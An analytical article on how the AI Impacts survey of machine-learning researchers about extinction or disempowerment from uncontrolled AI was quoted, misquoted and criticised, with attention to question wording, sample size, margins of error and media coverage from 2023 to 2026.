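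On March 24 the historian Yuval Noah Harari joined them for a New York Times guest essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They wrote that AI Impacts had surveyed over 700 academics and researchers, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment "from future A.I. systems". The 10% figure comes from the control question, though the essay's wording is close to that of the general question. In April, Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) repeated the sentence and the plane comparison. Sundin also quotes a version from Time magazine, by the physicist Max Tegmark, that mentions neither control nor disempowerment.

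| Version | Answer | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control question, 2022 | 81 of 162 gave 10% or more | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Klein | Median of 10% | Same | Same |
| "The AI Dilemma" | Half gave 10% or more | Inability to control AI | Extinction |
| NBC interview | Nearly half gave 10% or more | AI | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
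| Harari and colleagues | Half gave 10% or more | Future AI systems | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Tegmark in Time | Half gave 10% or more | AI | Extinction |

### What the short versions leave out

Harris's talk and Tegmark's article both leave out disempowerment, which the survey question combined with extinction. The effect of this omission is unknown because AI Impacts never asked about the two outcomes separately. A researcher who answered 10% might have put 2% on everyone dying and 8% on people living under the permanent rule of machines. Quoting that answer as a 10% chance of extinction would overstate the researcher's estimate fivefold. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind.

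None of the versions in the table mentions the lower median on the general question. Sundin accuses Harris, Tegmark and Harari of choosing the question "where the risk assessment is twice as high". The omission hides the best evidence of how unreliable the numbers are. Readers who saw 5% for AI in general next to 10% for loss of control, which is only one way AI could go wrong, would realise that the answers depend on the wording.

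Harari and colleagues can partly defend changing the cause from loss of control to AI in general, since consistent researchers would give AI in general at least as high a probability. But the 149 people who answered the general question had a median of 5%, so fewer than half of them gave 10% or more. The error is probably small, because 47% of those who answered the general question in 2023 gave 10% or more, which means "nearly half" would have been about right.

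The essay also describes the respondents as "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts chose them because they had published at two conferences, regardless of where they worked.

### Whether 162 answers are enough

The number of answers drew the most criticism. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt cited Mitchell's count in *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* (2023). She called it "quite a stretch" to treat 81 people, some of them students, as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members, and she wanted the New York Times and Time to print corrections. Sundin divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted and concluded that the question had a 4% response rate.

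That 4% is the product of two very different fractions. About 17% of the people contacted took part, and about 22% of those who took part answered the control question:

0.17 × 0.22 ≈ 0.04

The first fraction leaves room for non-response bias. The second is mostly the result of AI Impacts giving the question to a random part of the sample. If AI Impacts had shown the question to a tenth as many people, Sundin's response rate would have fallen to 0.4%, but unworried researchers would have had no new opportunity to avoid the question.

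Grace makes this argument in the FAQ, which AI Impacts published on October 31, 2025. Because the selection is random, she writes, the people who answer each question are "an unbiased sample of the larger population". She is describing the 2023 survey, in which almost everyone who started finished. Her argument is a little weaker for 2022, when about a quarter of respondents left before the end, because the 162 were randomly selected from those who stayed rather than from all 738.

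An unbiased sample can still be too small to be precise. For a share *p* of *n* random answers, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

- 2022: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) = 7.7 points, so a range of about 42% to 58%
- 2023: 1.96 × √(0.514 × 0.486 / 661) = 3.8 points, so a range of about 48% to 55%

A random sample of 162 people has almost the same margin of error whether it is drawn from five thousand researchers or five hundred thousand. Weiss-Blatt's comparison with the whole field is therefore a weak argument that 162 answers were too few, but it is a good objection to the phrase "AI researchers". AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in a single year, and even if all of them had answered, the survey could not have shown what researchers elsewhere think.

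The 2023 survey largely resolves the complaint about the small subset. It had four times as many answers to the control question, from authors at six venues instead of two, and 51.4% of the answers were 10% or higher, compared with 50% in 2022. The small difference fits Grace's argument, since the share in a random group of 162 should be within about eight percentage points of the share in a much larger group. The comparison is imperfect because opinions could have changed between the surveys, and non-response bias could have inflated both shares.

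661 answers are too few to tell whether the true share is just above or just below half, but the difference doesn't matter in practice to a reader. The 2023 share averaged about 47% across all three versions of the extinction question.

Weiss-Blatt counted the lack of peer review against the survey as well. That objection lapsed when a journal published the 2023 paper.

### The plane comparison

The plane analogy did as much as the percentage to make the claim memorable, but it has its own problems. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called it "wildly misleading" because engineers base estimates of flight safety on well-understood physics and plenty of data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse have no comparable basis. Sundin argued that superintelligent AI does not exist yet, so asking today's researchers about its danger is like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 how safe a jumbo jet would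 be.

Sundin's version has held up less well than Giansiracusa's. AI systems have advanced a lot since May 2023, but there is still no record of past extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

Giansiracusa added that AI experts benefit when people believe AI is powerful, whereas airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is risky. If commercial interest were pushing the estimates up, researchers in industry should have given higher estimates than academics. In 2023 the median was 5% in both groups, though academics may also benefit when people think their subject is important.

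The comparison also changes the time scale. A plane passenger is concerned with the risk on one flight, but the question about loss of control has no deadline. A respondent could answer 10% while expecting no serious danger for a century.

Sundin showed how easily the same survey could be quoted optimistically, with the mock summary "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" On the overall-impact question, 110 of 559 people gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while 50 gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. The median for an extremely good outcome was 10%, so a fairer optimistic counterpart to Harris's line would be that half of those respondents saw at least a 10% chance of one.

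### The opposite slip in 2024

When AI Impacts published the 2023 results, some news outlets made the reverse mistake. In January 2024, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% was the median for AI advances in general, and the median for loss of control was 10%. A picture caption in the same article said "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance on the control question, but about half of them did.

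Harari and colleagues presented the number from the loss-of-control question as the estimate for extinction from AI in general, while Gizmodo presented the number from the general question as the estimate for extinction from loss of control. Both mistakes are easy to make, because most people would assume that two questions with such similar wording have the same answer, or that the number for loss of control is smaller.

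Other outlets confused the statistics. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gave 5% as the mean for both the general and the hundred-year question, but 5% was the median for both, and the means were about three times as high. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* had already warned readers of the 2022 results that a median of 5% does not imply that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

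### Whether the questions themselves are alarmist

Scientific American argued that the survey's framing exaggerates apocalyptic risk. It relied mainly on comments from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich objected that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He said that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven thought that vague talk of extinction obscured more urgent problems.

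Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of everything else. She responded to the suggestion that money from effective altruists had shaped the questions by saying that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

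Dietterich objected to assuming HLMI, but only one of the four questions about catastrophe makes that assumption. That question, on overall impact, had the lowest mean in 2023. The survey's own data offer better support for the charge of exaggeration, because the question that named loss of control had a higher mean than the one that named AI advances. Even so, this difference shows only that wording can move the answers by a few points. To show that the survey exaggerates, a critic would need a neutral wording that draws much lower answers, and it is hard to say how to ask about human extinction neutrally. Dietterich's doubt that respondents had analyzed the questions carefully is harder to answer, since AI Impacts did not make them justify their numbers.

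### Other numbers in 2025 and 2026

More recent campaigning and reporting have also relied on other figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* cites the 48% of respondents in 2022 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The page describes the outcome correctly, but the share had fallen to 38% in 2023, when nearly five times as many people answered the question. A month after the book came out, Karanam used the University College London survey to argue that AI researchers are not especially concerned about extinction.

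In an FAQ from the same autumn, Grace summarises the ESPAI result as a median of at least 5% across thousands of researchers, and mentions in brackets that one question got 10%. In November 2026, Kauk also treated the answers to the general question as the expert view.

In September 2026 the public argument focused on the odds that prominent individuals give. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It also cited the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for extinction from AI and Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%. These figures resemble the old survey claim, but Hubinger's is far stronger than a 10% answer to the control question because it is limited to ten years and to extinction alone. The ESPAI median for extinction or severe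 disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%.

Journalists can report the survey's result on loss of control more accurately with shares than with medians, because people's preference for round numbers makes the medians look further apart than the answers were. For example, they could write: "Of the 661 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question about humans' inability to control advanced AI, 51% saw at least a 10% chance that it would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Of the 1,321 who answered the same question about AI advances in general, 47% did."
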